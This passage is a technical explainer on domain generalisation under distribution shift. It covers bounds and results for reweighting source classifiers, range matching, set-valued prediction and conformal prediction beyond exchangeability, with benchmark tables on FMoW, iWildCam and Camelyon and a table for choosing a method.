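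The bound on the error in the combined classifier's parameters has terms for finite data, source coverage and errors in the learned features. With $K$ neighbours chosen from $E$ sources, the coverage term is proportional to $(K/E)^{1/m}$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions in which style varies. For one neighbour, 64 sources and $m=5$, this factor is 0.44, and halving it requires a total of 2,048 sources.

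If the learned features have a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon_{\text{rep}}$, the parameter error grows by a constant times

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt2+R_\beta R_c/2}{\mu}+L_\beta\right)\varepsilon_{\text{rep}}.$$

Here $R_c$ and $R_\beta$ bound the sizes of the features and parameters, μ measures how sharply the source risk curves around its minimum, and $L_\beta$ measures how fast the rule changes with style. The corresponding term in the risk is quadratic in the feature error. With $R_c=R_\beta=2$, μ = 0.1 and $L_\beta=1$, a feature error of 0.01 adds 0.35 to the parameter error and 0.49 nats to the risk, ignoring unspecified constants. Halving the feature error reduces the risk term to 0.12. So the features must still be very accurate when μ is small, despite the quadratic rate.

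The quadratic rate also requires that the errors in the learned features carry no information about the label beyond what the ideal features provide. The bound therefore doesn't cover the most worrying errors, such as colour leaking into the features in Colored MNIST, because colour carries extra information about the label. LADDER also can't detect a change in the labelling rule that doesn't affect the inputs, as when two hospitals have the same scanner and similar patients but different diagnostic habits.

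Jiang and colleagues tested it on satellite images with 62 types of land use (FMoW) and on the iWildCam wildlife photographs. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Method | FMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7 | 42.3 |
| Source classifiers with equal weights | 49.7 | 44.4 |
| LADDER | 50.2 | 61.7 |

On FMoW, most of the gain came from the features and separate classifiers, since equal weights did nearly as well. On iWildCam, the weighting mattered a great deal, though LADDER also used camera identities to group the target images. LADDER's macro F1 on iWildCam, a score that counts rare and common species equally, was 11.6, against 14.7 for the best competing method. In FMoW's worst region, LADDER's accuracy was 31.5%, less than one point above ERM, so these results are stronger evidence of better average performance than of protection in the worst case.

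### Matching ranges instead of distributions

Another option is to require less invariance. Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang (2023), in *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances*, require only that certain learned features have the same minimum and maximum in every domain. Disease severity, for example, might cover the same range at every hospital even if severe cases are more common at some. A method that matches only the range can then use severity as a feature, whereas matching the whole distribution would mean rejecting or distorting it, which leads to the unavoidable errors described earlier when label proportions differ.

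Ranges can separate stable from unstable features. Suppose $z_1$ ranges from 0 to 1 in both domains, $z_2$ ranges from 0 to 1 in one and from 0 to 2 in the other, and all combinations of values occur. The mixture $z_1+0.5z_2$ has a maximum of 1.5 in the first domain and 2 in the second, so it fails the test, and only features that leave out $z_2$ pass.

In general, the theorem requires a suitable pair of domains for each combination of signs the weights can take. With $d$ underlying features, that can mean $2^{d+1}$ domains, or 2,048 for $d=10$. Extra assumptions about the shape of the ranges reduce the number to about $d$.

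The experiments succeeded with far fewer domains. With 16 domains and 32 underlying features mixed linearly, the features learned by matching ranges explained 90% of the variance of the stable features and 10% of the variance of the unstable ones. On images of balls, the figures were 65% and 19%. Matching distributions as well as ranges improved them to 81% and 18%.

This method uses no labels, so it gives no guarantee on target risk, and a stable feature may be useless for prediction. It would also keep colour in the standard Colored MNIST problem, because red and green both occur in every domain. Range matching therefore only builds a representation, and designers still have to test the label rule separately. Minimum and maximum values are sensitive to outliers, so one faulty reading can make a stable feature look unstable.

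### Predicting a set of labels

A classifier can also express uncertainty by returning a set of labels. Its *coverage* is the probability that the set contains the true label. In Colored MNIST, the shape indicates the true label 75% of the time in every domain. Suppose a classifier always includes the label the shape indicates and adds the other label 60% of the time. Its coverage is $0.75+0.25\times0.6=0.90$ in every domain, and its sets contain 1.6 labels on average.

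In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) predict a set of labels for each input and aim for at least 90% *recall* for every label in every domain. This means that when a label is the true one, the set contains it at least 90% of the time. Overall coverage, the share of all inputs whose set contains the true label, wouldn't be enough for diagnosis. If 10% of patients are ill, always predicting "healthy" gives 90% coverage but misses every ill patient.

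They prove that, for linear predictors with at least two features, no number of training domains gives a uniform guarantee for new domains unless something restricts what domains can look like. If each label's features are Gaussian, with a covariance that differs between domains only in scale, the required number of domains is of order

$$\frac{k^2\big(d+\ln(k/\alpha)\big)}{q^2}$$

for $k$ labels, $d$ features, a failure probability α and at most a fraction $q$ of new domains below the target recall. With $k=2$, $d=10$, α = 0.05 and $q=0.1$, that is about 5,500 domains before an unspecified constant. Like the quantile guarantees described earlier, this one covers most domains drawn from a population and not all of them.

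Their method, SET-COVER, minimises set size while meeting the recall target in every training domain. They compared it with a simpler method, robust conformal prediction, which includes a label if its score passes the threshold of at least one training domain. The table gives the percentage of unseen domains that reached 90% recall for every label, with the typical set size in brackets. Camelyon contains tissue images with and without tumours, and they kept only the three most common classes in each of the other two datasets.

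| Dataset | ERM | Robust conformal | SET-COVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | 63% (1.00) | 93% (1.79) | 71% (1.05) |
| FMoW | 8% (1.00) | 43% (1.17) | 72% (1.10) |
| iWildCam | 71% (1.00) | 86% (2.00) | 82% (1.01) |

The FMoW improvement is large relative to the small increase in set size, although the 72% has an uncertainty of 22 points. On Camelyon, robust conformal prediction reached the target in most domains, but it did so by giving both possible answers most of the time, so its guarantee is close to vacuous. SET-COVER gave smaller sets and missed the target in 29% of domains.

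### Conformal coverage under a shift

Ordinary *conformal prediction* sets a threshold using labelled calibration examples that the model hasn't trained on. It scores each example by how badly the model's prediction fits the true label, and for 90% coverage the threshold is roughly the 90th percentile of these scores. The prediction set for a new input contains every label whose score is below the threshold. The coverage guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning that reordering the calibration and test examples wouldn't change their joint distribution, and this fails when the test examples come from a new domain.

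Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the resulting loss of coverage. If the examples are independent, calibration example $i$ has weight $w_i$, and its distribution differs from the target's by a total variation of $t_i$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(2t_i-t_i^2)}{1+\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose half of 1,000 calibration examples come from a hospital with $t=0.02$ and half from one with $t=0.30$. With equal weights, a nominal 90% guarantee falls to 63%. Ignoring the second hospital raises it to 86%. But designers must fix the weights without looking at the data, so they need to know beforehand which hospital resembles the target. On Australian electricity data, where conditions drift over time, Barber and colleagues gave recent examples more weight. This kept coverage near 90% during a long period when the standard method's coverage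 was far lower.

If all the calibration examples come from one distribution, *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a tighter limit of $t$. A total variation of 0.1 then leaves at least 80% coverage instead of 71%. The paper calls total variation impractical to estimate without knowing the densities, and develops alternatives that use unlabelled target data.

Barber and colleagues prove that their bound remains valid when the shift is measured in the scores instead of the data, which is often better. For example, the total variation distance between the 90% and 10% domains of Colored MNIST is 0.8, which makes the data-based bound useless. But a classifier that uses only shape, which is an invariant representation, has the same distribution of scores in both domains, so the conformal guarantee holds exactly, with no loss of coverage.

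*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between two cumulative distribution functions. If scores lie on 100 evenly spaced values and all shift by half the spacing, the total variation is 1 but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.01. The paper constructs a case in which the bound based on total variation can't guarantee 90% coverage at any setting, but a modified interval based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance guarantees it as the sample grows.

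### Which method to use

The choice depends mainly on what the designers know about the target and what data they can get from it.

| Situation | Method | What designers must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs may move slightly in any direction | Distributionally robust optimisation with a small radius | The radius, and that labels stay the same |
| The target may differ more strongly than the sources, but in the same directions | Anchor regression, for numerical outcomes | How much more strongly |
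| Some labelled target examples are available | Choosing among candidate models | That at least one candidate is good, or that there are enough labels for a target-only model |
| Unlabelled target inputs and many varied sources are available | Reweighting source classifiers | That similar inputs imply similar label rules |
| Feature frequencies vary, but their ranges don't | Range matching | That the target has the same ranges and label rule |
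| A person can act on a shortlist of labels | Set-valued or conformal prediction | That coverage carries over to the target |

If any target labels are available, designers should usually use about a hundred of them to measure the finished classifier's error rate. Measuring the label-rule change in the tipping-point example would take far more labels. If about 30% of patients with a given blood reading are ill, estimating that rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,100 patients with that reading at the new hospital.
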